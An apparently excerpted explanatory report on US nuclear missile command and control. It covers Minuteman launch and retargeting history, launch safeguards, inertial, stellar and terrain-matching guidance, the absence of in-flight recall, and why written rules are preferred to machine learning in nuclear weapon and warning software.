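A Minuteman crew works in an underground launch centre miles from its missiles. Crawford (2024), who writes a newsletter, describes the procedure as a checklist. The crew checks the order against secret codes, enables the missiles by remote command and sends them targeting information. They then turn their keys, and "the rest is automated". The crew sees only a series of indicator lights during the launch.

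The key turn is the last human action. A crew member could refuse to perform it, but under the procedure the crew judges only whether the order is valid, not whether the launch should happen. The crew cannot independently view the warning data and does not choose the target.

STRATCOM has a reliability measure for this step. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) quotes a 2020 instruction that defines it as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". The measure therefore counts both a radio that doesn't receive a valid order and a crew that hesitates over one as failures.

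### Changing a missile's target

A ballistic missile flies to the target stored in its computer at launch, so someone has to load the right data beforehand. For the first Minuteman missiles, which entered service in the early 1960s, setting a target also meant physical work in the silo. The guidance system contained a platform that had to point in a precise direction relative to the target. To set a new direction, technicians had to turn the missile and the optical instrument that checked its alignment, according to *ICBM Command and Control* by Adkins, an Air Force major who worked on ICBM programmes at Air Force Space Command.

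Minuteman II and III did away with this. According to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024), the optical instrument stayed in one position and a rotating mirror let the platform turn inside the missile. Adkins writes that Minuteman II could be retargeted remotely. But *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a Minuteman history site, describes technicians carrying new target tapes to every silo until the Command Data Buffer arrived in the 1970s. Both accounts can be right if crews could switch remotely between targets already stored in the missile but technicians had to load new ones.

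The Command Data Buffer let crews send new target data to the missiles by cable. The first squadron to convert, at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, finished on 16 November 1973, and the rest of its wing followed in January 1975, according to *Appendix 3.8 Wing V Chronology* (2016). The wing at Minot in North Dakota finished in June 1976, as *Appendix 3.6 Wing III Chronology* (2016) records.

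In the mid-1990s the Air Force installed new consoles called REACT, short for Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting. Strategic Air Command had asked for them in August 1986 because it expected Soviet weapons to leave less time for warning and reaction, and because the Soviet Union had more mobile targets. In November 1987 headquarters planners also complained that 25 years of separate modifications to the launch centres had produced "task saturation, confusion and the potential for error" for the crews, particularly in a crisis. REACT put communications, weapon control and retargeting on one two-person console.

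| Method | Time for one missile | Time for the whole Minuteman force |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians carry tapes to the silos | 16 to 24 hours | weeks, or 45 days in one account |
| Command Data Buffer, from 1973 | 30 to 40 minutes | about 20 hours |
| REACT, from the mid-1990s | a few minutes | less than 10 hours |

None of these times comes from an official document. The times for one missile under the two later systems come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, and the times for the whole force come from the Minuteman history site. The 16 to 24 hours and the 45 days come from a weaker source, Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting REACT*. Payne confirms only that REACT "significantly shortened" retargeting and launch, in the Air Force article *The Minuteman III legacy*.

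The numbers are at least consistent with each other. The force had 1,000 missiles at its peak, so at 16 to 24 hours each, 15 to 22 teams working round the clock could have finished in 45 days. Under the Command Data Buffer, each squadron's 50 missiles shared a cable network. If the squadrons worked in parallel, each changing one missile at a time, 30 minutes per missile would add up to 25 hours, not far from the 20 hours in the table.

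REACT made the crews faster. Adkins writes that it automated the functions of the older consoles but left the command network unchanged, including cables from the early 1960s. People still chose the targets, and the machines prepared the data, sent them and checked that they had arrived correctly.

Even ten hours is far too long during an attack. Crews could retarget a few missiles in the minutes available, but the rest would have to use targets already stored in them or prepared by planners for quick selection. The time needed for retargeting is therefore one limit on the President's ability to improvise a large attack.

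### Keeping a fault from becoming a launch

The Pentagon recognised early that a system that makes missiles easier to launch and redirect could also make mistakes easier. In July 1961 the Secretary of Defense sent the Air Force a memorandum titled "Minuteman Flexibility and Safety", which is listed in the contents of Air Force Systems Command's *Appendix 6.1 Fletcher Committee Report Redacted* (2016).

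The main protection against a machine fault is that a launch needs several things that a fault is unlikely to produce by itself, including a valid code. Suppose, for illustration, that an order must contain a secret eight-digit number. A fault that scrambles digits at random would produce the right number once in 100 million attempts. The faulty chip of June 1980 could produce a false warning much more easily, because a warning message could contain any number of missiles.

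Coded locks keep the weapons disabled until the correct code arrives. Encryption protects commands sent between the crews and the missiles. The first Minuteman network relied on physical protection of its cables, but the Air Force added cryptographic checks in the 1970s. To guard against error and sabotage, when a crew changes a missile's target data remotely, a second launch centre checks the new data, and a mismatch stops the change.

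The other main protection is the two-person rule, which prevents anyone from carrying out a critical step alone. It works well against one person who is malicious, confused or ill. The Department of Defense also restricts nuclear command duties to people with the right training and security clearance who have shown that they are reliable. These rules cover maintenance staff and guards as well as the officers who would turn the keys.

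Requiring two people gives less protection if both have the same wrong information. If the President ordered a launch because of a false alarm, the order would carry genuine codes, both crew members would find it valid, and the locks would open. All these safeguards test whether an order is authentic, so protection against a mistaken order has to come earlier, from the people who assess the warning and from the President.

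Every extra check also creates another way for a genuine order to fail. A crew that receives a damaged message may be unable to authenticate it, and a lock can jam. Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, considers it effectively "impossible" to meet both conflicting demands on NC3. STRATCOM can test crews and equipment repeatedly to estimate how reliably they would carry out a genuine order. The chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch is much harder to estimate, because the dangerous cases are rare and may involve a combination of faults that no tester has thought of.

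### How far the prepared plans make the choice

Horowitz and colleagues warn that automated systems could leave leaders fewer options and make it harder for them to control escalation. The planning calculations partly support this concern. In the example above, the plan needs one missile to attack the target if it launches promptly, but eight if they launch only after an attack. A President who heard only those two results would have a strong reason to launch early. The comparison depends on the assumed 20% chance of survival, which no one would have time to examine during the briefing.

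Time pressure makes a prepared plan hard to reject. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision. A President can still refuse every plan in the book, but altering one would probably be much harder.

The opposing argument is that only prepared plans give a President any control in so short a time. Without them, the President would have to let officers work out which weapons go to which targets and when, or give up the option of a quick response. The Congressional Research Service adds that the President can wait for better information, and defenders of the prompt options argue that having both choices strengthens deterrence. Outside analysts believe that recent reviews have added more limited options, some of them without nuclear weapons.

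The history of retargeting supports this side. When technicians had to visit every silo to retarget its missile, the Minuteman force was suited to one large attack on fixed targets. Automated retargeting made smaller and more varied attacks practical. Computers have therefore given Presidents more options overall, though a President under attack can use only those that are ready.

Time pressure is also much weaker outside a launch under attack. If the President were considering using nuclear weapons first, or responding later from submarines, there could be time to question the calculations and ask STRATCOM for a new plan.

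Prepared plans give a President more control than having no plans, but they also shape the choice through assumptions the President may never have seen. People made those assumptions, possibly under an earlier President's guidance. A new President can change the guidance or ask how much each plan depends on launching early, but must do so before a crisis begins.

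## How a missile steers itself after launch

After the crew turns its keys, the missile gets no further instructions from the people who chose its target, which is stored in its onboard computer. A ballistic missile steers almost entirely while its engines burn. The guidance software has to bring the missile to a velocity from which gravity will carry it to the target, and stop the thrust at that moment.

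### The guidance cycle

The software repeats the same steps throughout powered flight. It reads the missile's acceleration and rotation from onboard sensors, adds the effect of gravity, and updates its estimates of velocity and position. It then calculates the velocity the missile would need at that position to coast to the target. Subtracting the present velocity gives the velocity still to be gained. The software steers the thrust to reduce this difference and stops the thrust when the difference reaches zero.

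Accelerometers measure the missile's acceleration. Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), a history of the company that designs guidance for American submarine missiles, compares them to a blindfolded passenger who can feel a car speed up, brake and turn. Gyroscopes measure the missile's rotation. The software needs both measurements because acceleration along the missile's length might be mostly forward or mostly upward, depending on which way the missile points. Neither instrument can provide the missile's starting position, speed or direction.

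The guidance system has to calculate gravity from a formula because an accelerometer cannot detect it. When a missile falls freely, gravity pulls the accelerometer and everything around it equally, so the instrument reads zero even though the missile's velocity changes by about 9.8 m/s every second. The formula depends on the missile's position, since gravity points towards the centre of the Earth, but the system also uses gravity to calculate that position. In the 1940s this circularity seemed to rule out guidance that relied only on instruments inside a closed box. The problem is manageable if the missile starts from a known place, because a position error of 1 km changes the calculated direction of gravity by less than a hundredth of a degree.

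### A flat-Earth example

A classroom version of the problem ignores the air and the curve of the Earth. The distance a coasting missile covers is then:

*range = 2 × forward speed × upward speed ÷ 9.81*

To travel 500 km at a 45-degree angle, the missile needs about 1,566 m/s forward and 1,566 m/s upward, which combine to a speed of 2,215 m/s. A steeper or flatter path could also reach the target but would need more speed.

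Suppose the missile is now moving at 1,500 m/s forward and 1,400 m/s upward. It must gain another 66 m/s forward and 166 m/s upward. Most of the speed it still needs is upward, so the engine has to push at a steeper angle than the missile's current path. The angle must be a little steeper again because gravity reduces the missile's upward speed by about 10 m/s every second.

If the engine accelerates the missile at 50 m/s² (an invented figure) and pushes at 72.5 degrees above the horizontal, it adds 15 m/s forward and 48 m/s upward each second. Gravity reduces the 48 to 38. The remaining seconds of the burn look like this:

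| Seconds | Forward speed (m/s) | Upward speed (m/s) | Forward speed still to gain | Upward speed still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 66 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,515 | 1,438 | 51 | 128 |
| 2 | 1,530 | 1,476 | 36 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,545 | 1,514 | 21 | 52 |
| 4 | 1,560 | 1,551 | 6 | 15 |
| 4.4 | 1,566 | 1,566 | 0 | 0 |

The table's speeds are for a missile at the launch point. Once the missile has climbed and covered part of the distance, it needs less speed. At 20 km up and 20 km along, for example, it would need only about 1,503 m/s both horizontally and vertically at the same angle. The software must therefore keep recalculating the required velocity as the missile moves.

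The cycle also corrects for an engine that does not perform as planned. If the thrust is 5% too weak, the accelerometers measure the shortfall and the software keeps the engine burning for about 4.7 seconds instead of 4.4. A timer set to 4.4 seconds would leave the missile more than 4 km short of its target.

In this example, an error of 1 m/s in the final speed moves the impact by about 450 m. A person would be a poor substitute for the software at this step, even with a perfect radio link and display. Someone who watched the numbers and pressed a button to stop the engine might take a fifth of a second to react, and that delay alone would carry the missile about 4 km too far.

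### How small errors grow

The software adds up thousands of measurements, so it also adds up their errors. Suppose an accelerometer always reads 0.01 m/s² too low, which is about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. After 100 seconds, the software's estimate of the speed is wrong by 1 m/s and its estimate of the position is wrong by 50 m:

*speed error = 0.01 × 100 = 1 m/s*

*position error = ½ × 0.01 × 100² = 50 m*

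After 200 seconds, the speed error has doubled to 2 m/s and the position error has quadrupled to 200 m. The software cannot detect either error from the accelerometer, because it estimates velocity from the faulty readings. It will stop the thrust when the calculated difference reaches zero, even though the missile's actual velocity is still wrong.

An error in direction can matter as much. If the gyroscopes are wrong by a tenth of a degree, a missile travelling at 2,215 m/s drifts sideways at about 3.9 m/s. The missile coasts for 319 seconds in the flat-Earth example, so it lands about 1.2 km to one side of the target.

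These errors matter more over long distances. On the 10,000 km path described earlier, each metre per second of error moves the impact by about 6 km, 13 times as far as in the flat-Earth example. A builder of long-range missiles must therefore use much better instruments, correct them during flight, or accept larger misses.

Draper compares the gradual build-up of error to a clock that drifts and needs resetting. A land-based ballistic missile has a short powered flight and launches from a fixed silo, so good instruments can be enough to keep it accurate. Accuracy is harder to maintain for missiles launched from submarines, which move, and for cruise missiles, which fly under power for much longer.

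### Correcting a submarine's error with a star

A submerged submarine has to estimate its position from inertial instruments that may not have been corrected for a long time. Steven J. DiTullio, who heads Draper's missile-guidance work, told Burgess in *Q&A with Steven J. DiTullio, VP, Strategic Systems, Draper* that a submerged submarine cannot know exactly where it is at launch, and that its Trident missile corrects for the error by sighting a star during the flight.

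Stars are useful because astronomers know their directions precisely, and they are so far away that the missile's movement does not noticeably change those directions. The software uses a star catalogue, the time and its estimate of the missile's orientation to calculate where the chosen star should appear. If the star appears a tenth of a degree to the left of that point, the estimated orientation is wrong by the same amount. On a flight of 7,400 km, an uncorrected heading error of that size would move the impact point by about 10 km.

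The sighting can also reveal an error in the launch position, though less directly. Before launch, the guidance system determines which way is "up" partly from the position estimated by the submarine's navigation system. That direction changes by about one degree for every 111 km across the Earth's surface. If the submarine is 1 km from its estimated position, the missile's reference direction can be off by about 0.009 degrees, and the star will appear off by a similar amount.

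Sighting a single star doesn't reveal every error. If the missile's estimate of its orientation is off by a rotation around the line to the star, the star still appears in the right place. A single sighting also doesn't show how much of a discrepancy comes from the submarine's position and how much from the gyroscopes. The software divides the correction between them according to how large each error is likely to be, much as a tracking filter weighs a prediction against a new measurement. DiTullio acknowledged that one star would normally give a poor fix, but said that a well-chosen one allows enough simplifying assumptions to overcome this. The missile is less accurate when the sun or moon is in the way or no suitable star is available.

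### Matching the ground below a cruise missile

A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft, with its engine running all the way. At 800 km/h it takes three hours to cover 2,400 km. If its inertial system drifts by 1 km an hour (an invented figure), the missile will end up about 3 km off course unless something corrects it. Since the 1980s, American nuclear-armed cruise missiles have used the shape of the ground to correct their drift.

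The missile measures the height of the ground beneath it at several points in a row. Its computer then compares the results with strips of a stored map. Suppose it measures heights of 12, 15, 11 and 18, in tens of metres. The map has two strips that could lie beneath the missile:

| | Heights | Differences from the measurements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 12, 15, 11, 18 | | |
| First strip | 10, 16, 14, 13 | 2, 1, 3, 5 | 11 |
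| Second strip | 12, 14, 11, 19 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |

The second strip fits much better, so the software places the missile above it. The software then uses the strip's location on the map to correct its estimate of the missile's position and turn the missile back towards its planned route. The inertial system tracks the missile's movement from the corrected position until the next match.

The method fails where the ground has no distinctive shape. Over a plain, the missile might measure 10, 11, 10 and 10. If one stored strip reads 10, 10, 10, 11 and another reads 10, 10, 11, 10, each differs from the measurements by a total of 2, and small measurement errors decide which appears to fit. The problem is worse over open water. Repeated ridges of similar height can also produce a convincing match in the wrong place.

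Snow, tree growth, a new quarry or an old surveying mistake can make the map wrong and increase the total for the correct strip. If the missile has drifted outside the mapped area, none of the strips is correct. As with the stored profiles of missile types, a careful rule rejects a poor best match. It should also reject one that barely beats the alternatives, and rely on the inertial system alone until the next match. SIPRI notes that rule-based systems need extensive updates to adapt to new situations. The stored map is an example, because the ground changes even though the matching formula can stay the same for decades.

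### How engineers did without a radio link

The first large guided ballistic missile, Germany's V-2 of the Second World War, used a simple analogue computer to control its direction, according to the Computer History Museum. American engineers of the early 1950s had two main options for guiding much longer flights. They could use radio guidance, in which a ground station tracks the rising missile, calculates corrections and transmits them, or inertial guidance, in which the missile tracks its own motion and calculates the corrections on board.

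Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did more than anyone else to make the second option practical. One of his students, Walter Wrigley, provided the theoretical basis in a 1941 dissertation on how to find the direction of "down" from a moving vehicle. Draper's laboratory tested its first inertial system in a bomber in 1949, using a tracker that followed the sun or a star to check the system during flight. The tests showed that flights of moderate length did not need the tracker.

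In February 1953 Charles Draper's team flew a bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles with a purely inertial system connected to the autopilot. Somewhere west of Denver, in thick cloud, the aircraft suddenly turned hard right. When the cloud cleared, the test pilot, Chip Collins, looked for landmarks and was amazed to find the plane still on course. The wind had shifted, and the system had corrected for it. Draper told a conference the next day that the accuracy "wasn't very good" and that they had been off by a few miles.

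In October 1953 the Air Force asked a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann to review Atlas, its first ICBM programme. Nuclear weapons were becoming lighter and more powerful, so the committee recommended relaxing the required accuracy from 1,500 feet (about 460 m) to between two and three nautical miles (about 4 to 6 km). According to Draper, this change led the committee to recommend a study of all-inertial guidance.

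Richard Battin, an applied mathematician, worked on the calculations with his mentor Hal Laning. Battin (2000), in *Oral History Transcript*, said they had to guide the missile without commands from the ground while its engine was on. They "couldn't look in any textbook" for how to calculate which way to point it and when to cut the thrust.

Laning and Battin's first method used a series approximation to describe the missile's path, but the onboard computers of the time could not handle it well. They gave it up after Battin's visit in the summer of 1955 to the company building Atlas. A few weeks later, Laning came up with the velocity-to-be-gained approach. They called it Q-guidance, after the symbol for a table of numbers in the equations. Battin said the letter had no meaning.

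The table describes how the required velocity changes as the missile moves, such as the drop from 1,566 to 1,503 m/s in the flat-Earth example. Large computers on land could calculate the table in advance, so the missile had to do only simple arithmetic. This mattered most for Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile, because neither the missile nor the submarine had room for a large computer. The Navy's technical director for Polaris, Levering Smith, later said that Q-guidance was the biggest reason for choosing Draper's laboratory to design the guidance system.

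Atlas never used Q-guidance, but the shorter-range Thor missile flew with it in December 1957. When computers improved, the laboratory replaced Q-guidance with explicit guidance for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris. Explicit guidance calculates the required velocity more directly during the flight. The original work was secret, but Battin documented much of his guidance research in a 1964 textbook, *Astronautical Guidance*, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Richard H. Battin* (2016).

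This history is better evidence of rule-based automation than anything public about the missile-warning software. Named people derived the formulas from the laws of motion, without training data. The code in today's missiles is secret, so outsiders cannot check every part of it, but records show that people devised its basic method.

### Why independence mattered

Early inertial guidance was not clearly more accurate than radio guidance. The Titan I missile entered service in 1962 with radio guidance, and according to Draper, the inertial system of its successor, Titan II, was about as accurate. The Air Force switched anyway, which suggests that it valued something other than accuracy.

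In a nuclear war, an enemy could jam a missile's radio guidance signal or destroy the ground station that sends it, and one station can guide only a limited number of missiles at a time. Relying on a station within radio range would be especially awkward for a submarine, which survives by hiding. Battin gave fear of Soviet interference as a reason for making the Apollo spacecraft independent of the ground, and that concern applies with more force to a weapon built for use against the Soviet Union.

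The same reasoning now applies to satellite navigation. A missile that needed GPS signals could miss if an enemy jammed them or attacked the satellites. A star sighting also uses outside information, but an enemy can't disable a star. DiTullio told Burgess that Trident's guidance is about as accurate as GPS. He works for the company that makes the guidance system and gave no figures, but if he is right, adding GPS would make the missile more vulnerable without making it much more accurate.

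An inertial missile steers without signals from the ground, but this also means that nobody can send it new information in flight. It depends entirely on what people loaded before launch and what its instruments measure afterwards. A radio-guided missile has a link through which people could change its course while the engines burn.

### Who decided how accurate missiles should be

Draper reports that missile accuracy improved more than twentyfold from the first Polaris to Trident II, mainly through better gyroscopes, accelerometers and computers. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist MacKenzie argues against treating this improvement as a natural or inevitable result of technical change. He based his history of missile guidance on 140 interviews with engineers, officers and officials, according to the bookseller Powell's.

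The company's own account supports him in places. While Draper's engineers were designing the guidance for Poseidon in the 1960s, the Secretary of Defense proposed a more accurate version to use against protected targets such as missile silos. The engineers added a star sensor. Although they knew how to build the more accurate missile, the government never put it into production because of political concern that it would make Poseidon a first-strike weapon, able to destroy Soviet missiles before they could launch.

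Star sighting, which had earlier been unacceptable, returned in the next missile, Trident I, begun in 1971. The Navy wanted twice Poseidon's range so that submarines could hide in a larger area of ocean, and it needed the star sensor to keep the same accuracy over the longer distance. For Trident II in the 1980s, star sighting was useful for a different purpose. The Navy now wanted to be able to destroy silos and command centres, and this goal largely determined the design of the guidance system.

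Engineers still had great influence. Charles Draper repeatedly promised more accuracy than officials were asking for, and governments could only choose an accuracy that engineers could build. But the Navy kept its existing submarine navigation equipment even though the system his laboratory developed in the early 1960s did well in sea trials. MacKenzie's argument fits these cases well. People decided how accurate the missiles needed to be, and those decisions affected which targets later Presidents could threaten.

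### The missiles now in service

Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, is the only American land-based ICBM. In 2023, Draper expected it to stay in service until at least 2035 and its replacement, Sentinel, to arrive in 2029. The Pentagon announced in 2024 that Sentinel would be several years late, so Minuteman's guidance system may have to last longer than planned.

The Navy began putting an updated guidance system into its Trident II missiles in November 2016 and planned to finish in 2025. The update lets the missile tolerate larger errors in the submarine's estimated position and speed at launch. The missile is due to stay in service until 2042. A second update is in development for the new Columbia-class submarines, which the Navy expects to operate into the 2080s.

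Draper reports that the updated system had succeeded in all 29 of its flight demonstrations by 2023. A system that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of 29 successes in a row. The Navy also tests missiles from submarines on patrol, at least four times a year according to DiTullio. Strategic Command calls a submarine back to port, technicians replace the warheads with test equipment, and the crew is not allowed to do any maintenance before the launch. This makes these tests more informative than tests of specially prepared missiles.

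### Why nobody can call a missile back

The National Security Archive states that the early ICBMs could not be recalled after launch, which fits how their designers described the problem. Battin described a missile that received no commands from the ground, so it could not receive an order to stop. Public descriptions of Minuteman III and Trident II also depict self-contained guidance and mention no recall. A secret recall device cannot be ruled out, but nothing public suggests that one exists.

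Turning a missile back would be physically impossible for most of its flight anyway. A coasting warhead lacks the fuel and wings that let a bomber turn round, so people could stop it only by destroying or disabling it.

The United States can destroy its test missiles in flight by sending a command to a receiver on board. In November 2023, controllers destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific when something went wrong during a test. An armed missile could in principle carry a similar receiver, so the lack of one is a design choice.

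Blair's timeline of a Russian attack shows how such a device might let the President stop a nuclear strike launched on a false warning. The last American silo missiles launch at about the time the first Russian warheads should land. If the warning was false, the lack of explosions would soon reveal the mistake while the American missiles were still more than 20 minutes from their targets. Without a way to destroy them in flight, everyone in the command centre could know that the alarm was false and still be unable to prevent a nuclear attack on a country that had not fired anything.

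The main objection is that an enemy who stole the code for destroying American missiles might be able to defeat the whole land-based force with a radio transmitter. An enemy who merely believed this was possible might also be harder to deter. Separate codes for each missile and strong encryption would reduce the danger, as they do for launch orders, but could not eliminate it. A President might also approve a launch more readily if it seemed reversible, and then find that the destruct signal had failed. Even so, the benefit is large when a convincing false alarm leaves little time to decide, which is the case the warning system handles worst.

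### What remains of the human decision

People play no part in guiding the missile during flight, so they control it only through the target, formulas and launch order they decided on beforehand. Horowitz and colleagues find the same pattern in older uses of automation in nuclear operations, which rely on mature technology and often keep decisions before launch under human control.

The guidance software carries out the human decision to attack a particular target by calculating how to point the engine and when to stop it. It has no rule for selecting a different target. It measures success only by the remaining difference between the missile's current velocity and the velocity it needs to reach the target. The calculation does not consider whether the attack is lawful, sensible or based on a false alarm.

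Someone who launches a Minuteman missile has authorised an attack on a particular place, although an instrument error may cause the warhead to miss it. A weapon that chose its own target would be very different, even if it too could not be recalled, because the person launching it would be authorising an attack without knowing exactly where it would fall. Horowitz and colleagues discuss the possibility of nuclear torpedoes that could select targets or evade defences on their own.

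Guidance software can reduce a velocity error of 1 m/s, but it cannot correct a mistaken reason for launching, which makes the quality of the decision before launch more important. If planners have stored the wrong coordinates and the checks on the target data have missed the mistake, better guidance will only deliver the warhead more precisely to the wrong place. If the target moves or the war ends during the flight, the missile will continue anyway.

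## Why fixed rules are preferred to learned models

Written rules work well for missile guidance because physicists know the laws of motion and a missile's instruments measure nearly everything the formulas need. Rules for missile warning are harder to write because sunlit clouds, unfamiliar rockets and faulty equipment produce readings that no programmer anticipated. Machine learning is often good at sorting such data, but as far as public sources show, the United States still relies mainly on written rules for both guidance and warning.

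Fixed rules are preferred partly because programmers wrote the first warning software decades before a learned model could have done the work, and replacing any part of a nuclear system is slow and risky. A better reason is that engineers can trace a written program's behaviour to a requirement, repeat a test and get the same result, and find the line that caused a fault. They also don't need examples of nuclear missile attacks to write a rule.

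### What the Air Force requires

The clearest official evidence is the Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended August 2022). Compliance is mandatory, though not for the Navy's Trident programme. The manual covers software that handles data used to target, arm, authorise, launch or monitor a nuclear weapon, so it is good evidence about Minuteman's launch and targeting software. It is not good evidence about warning software, because the list doesn't include detecting an attack.

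Several of its requirements concern predictability. Coding standards must "mandate deterministic and maintainable execution". Developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the smallest unit of the program, typically a single function. All source code, including code that another program generated, "should be intelligible and easily audited".

The rules also require that a program be unable to alter its own instructions or those of another program. Only a certified version may go into service, and inspectors can compare it bit by bit with the version they tested. Developers must put every change through the same full testing as the original code.

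For the most sensitive software, the checkers must come from a different company or a separate part of the government. They write their own tests, hide them from the developers, and look for sabotage as well as mistakes. The developer can't hire a former checker to work on the same programme for at least three years.

The most explicit ban on unpredictable behaviour rules out "any algorithm that uses random execution". It applies to software that must cancel a command when a person withdraws it, or return a weapon to a safe state. The manual treats a launch command that fails to get through as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, so its strictest timing rules apply to cancelling commands and making weapons safe. Warning software has no equivalent safe way to fail, because a false alarm and a missed attack could both be disastrous.

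None of these rules mentions machine learning, and a trained model with frozen parameters could meet several of them. It is deterministic, and inspectors could compare two copies of it bit by bit. The requirement for intelligible code would be harder to meet if the model had too many parameters for a checker to work out the rule it follows. A model that kept learning in service would also apparently become an uncertified version with each adjustment, because the manual counts parameters and data files that affect a weapon's actions as software.

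A programme that can't meet a requirement can apply for a deviation. The requirements may also have changed. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* announced a new edition of the manual, which the service expected to publish in 2025. The four broad safety standards behind the manual had stayed essentially the same since 1960, but the Pentagon has now updated them too, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

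### Tracing a result to its cause

In the toy rule for labelling missiles, the condition that the path must meet the ground comes from a requirement to ignore satellites. A checker can confirm that the condition excludes satellites and that no other line undoes it. The learned version has a weight for the lowest point of the path, but that weight came from the training examples rather than from a requirement, and different examples would have produced a different weight.

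This also makes some ordinary software tests useless for learned models. The Department of the Air Force recommends measuring statement coverage, the share of a program's lines that have run during testing, to find code that never runs. In a written program, low coverage means testers haven't tried some of the rules. The learned toy model has only one line, the sum that produces the score. A single test track runs that line, so coverage is 100% even though testers still know almost nothing about whether the weights are right.

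Traceability only helps with requirements that someone has thought of. Every line of the toy rule traces back to a sensible purpose, but its author still forgot about satellite launches.

### Repeating a test

A program that fails at random on 1% of its runs has a 37% chance of passing the same test 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). A deterministic program that passes a test once will always pass it, provided it starts in the same internal state. Engineers can also replay a recorded failure until they understand it. A learned model with frozen parameters can offer the same benefits, so this is an argument against randomness and learning during service.

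It is easier to choose tests for a written rule than for a learned model. The toy rule has three conditions, each either true or false, so eight tests cover every combination. A few more tests just above and below each threshold would catch most mistakes. A learned model's answer can change suddenly anywhere in its range of inputs, and its code doesn't show where.

This advantage shrinks quickly as programs grow. Ten independent conditions have 1,024 combinations, and fifty have about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take some 36,000 years to test at a thousand a second. Engineers therefore divide a program into parts that interact only in defined ways, as the Air Force manual requires, and test the parts separately. This works only if the parts don't affect each other in any other way. Even in 1981, nobody could have tested every path through the software of NORAD's 427M system.

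NORAD's staff could not reproduce the failure of November 1979, even though the system used written rules. A fault in a large network can be hard to reproduce because investigators may not know the exact input or internal state that caused it.

### Finding and fixing a fault

A change to a written rule can be narrow, while retraining may move every parameter. Suppose a learned model calculates this score, with speed in km/s and height in km, and labels anything above zero a missile:

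*score = 2 × speed + 0.010 × height − 5*

A research rocket near the top of its flight, moving at 1 km/s at a height of 320 km, scores 0.2, which is a false alarm. Engineers add research rockets to the training data, and retraining lowers the height weight to 0.009. The rocket now scores −0.12, so that fault has gone. But consider a real missile moving at 1.8 km/s at a height of 150 km:

*before: 2 × 1.8 + 0.010 × 150 − 5 = 0.1*

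*after: 2 × 1.8 + 0.009 × 150 − 5 = −0.05*

The software previously detected this missile but now misses it, although nobody intended to change how it detects missiles. Engineers would notice only if their tests included a similar missile. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

A programmer could instead add a rule to ignore a rocket launched from the research site at the announced time, without changing the missile's label. This leaves a small gap, because the software would also ignore a real missile launched from the same place at that time.

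Changes to written programs can also have unexpected effects. The Department of the Air Force warns that "many changes to software can have extended effects", so in its manual it asks for wide retesting even after an apparently harmless update. A written fix also may not work. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, programmers added software to recognise the false messages, but three days later the same fault led bomber crews to start their engines.

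The other drawback of fixed rules is that they take time to update. When another country builds a new missile, people have to find out how it behaves, write a profile for it, test the new rules and get them approved. Until then the warning system runs on the old rules. Machine learning can save people from working out by hand which features of the missile matter, but it doesn't remove the delay, since a model also needs examples of the new missile and has to be tested again after retraining.

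### Plenty of launches but no attacks

The lack of training data is a strong objection to using machine learning to identify attacks, but a weak one to using it to detect launches. American satellites detect rockets every day, so there are plenty of examples for training a model to decide whether a hot spot is a burning engine. But there are no real examples of a large Russian attack over the Arctic, or of a submarine firing a missile at Washington while other weapons destroy the radars, so a model could not learn from real data whether a launch is part of such an attack.

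In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) writes that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

Where the physics is known, written formulas can work better than models learned from examples. A coasting warhead follows the same equations whether it is heading for a test range or a city, so engineers can check an impact prediction on test flights and trust it in an attack. But a written rule about what an attack looks like, such as how many missiles to expect, is not based on data either. It is a guess, like Stanislav Petrov's expectation that a real American attack would be large.

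Simulation is the usual substitute for missing data, but a model trained on simulated attacks learns what the simulation's designers expected. A model trained on material like NORAD's test simulation of November 1979 would probably have classified the false alarm which that simulation caused as an attack, with high confidence.

The lack of real attacks makes both rule-based and learned software difficult to test. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need about 300 realistic attacks without a miss (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Engineers who use written rules can at least test each step on ordinary launches and reason about how the steps fit together.

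Even existing data can be hard to obtain. ISS Tracker's *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026) quotes Devin Elder, a business development director at Northrop Grumman, who told a conference in March that agencies with useful sensors "don't necessarily want to share raw data", perhaps because of secrecy. Elder's company sells systems that would use such data, but the complaint is believable because agencies designed many of these sensors for other purposes and have little to gain by releasing the readings.

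### Where machine learning is entering missile warning

The project closest to launch detection is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for the SBIRS satellites. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported in January 2024 that the company was refining the software and hoped to deliver it in early 2025. According to Agahi, the software judges how likely a tracked object is to be a missile from features such as how fast and how high it is flying and what shape it has. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gives the only published performance figure and writes that operational use would start in 2025. Neither schedule proves that the Space Force put the software into service, and in November 2026 Agahi still described what it could do "if successful".

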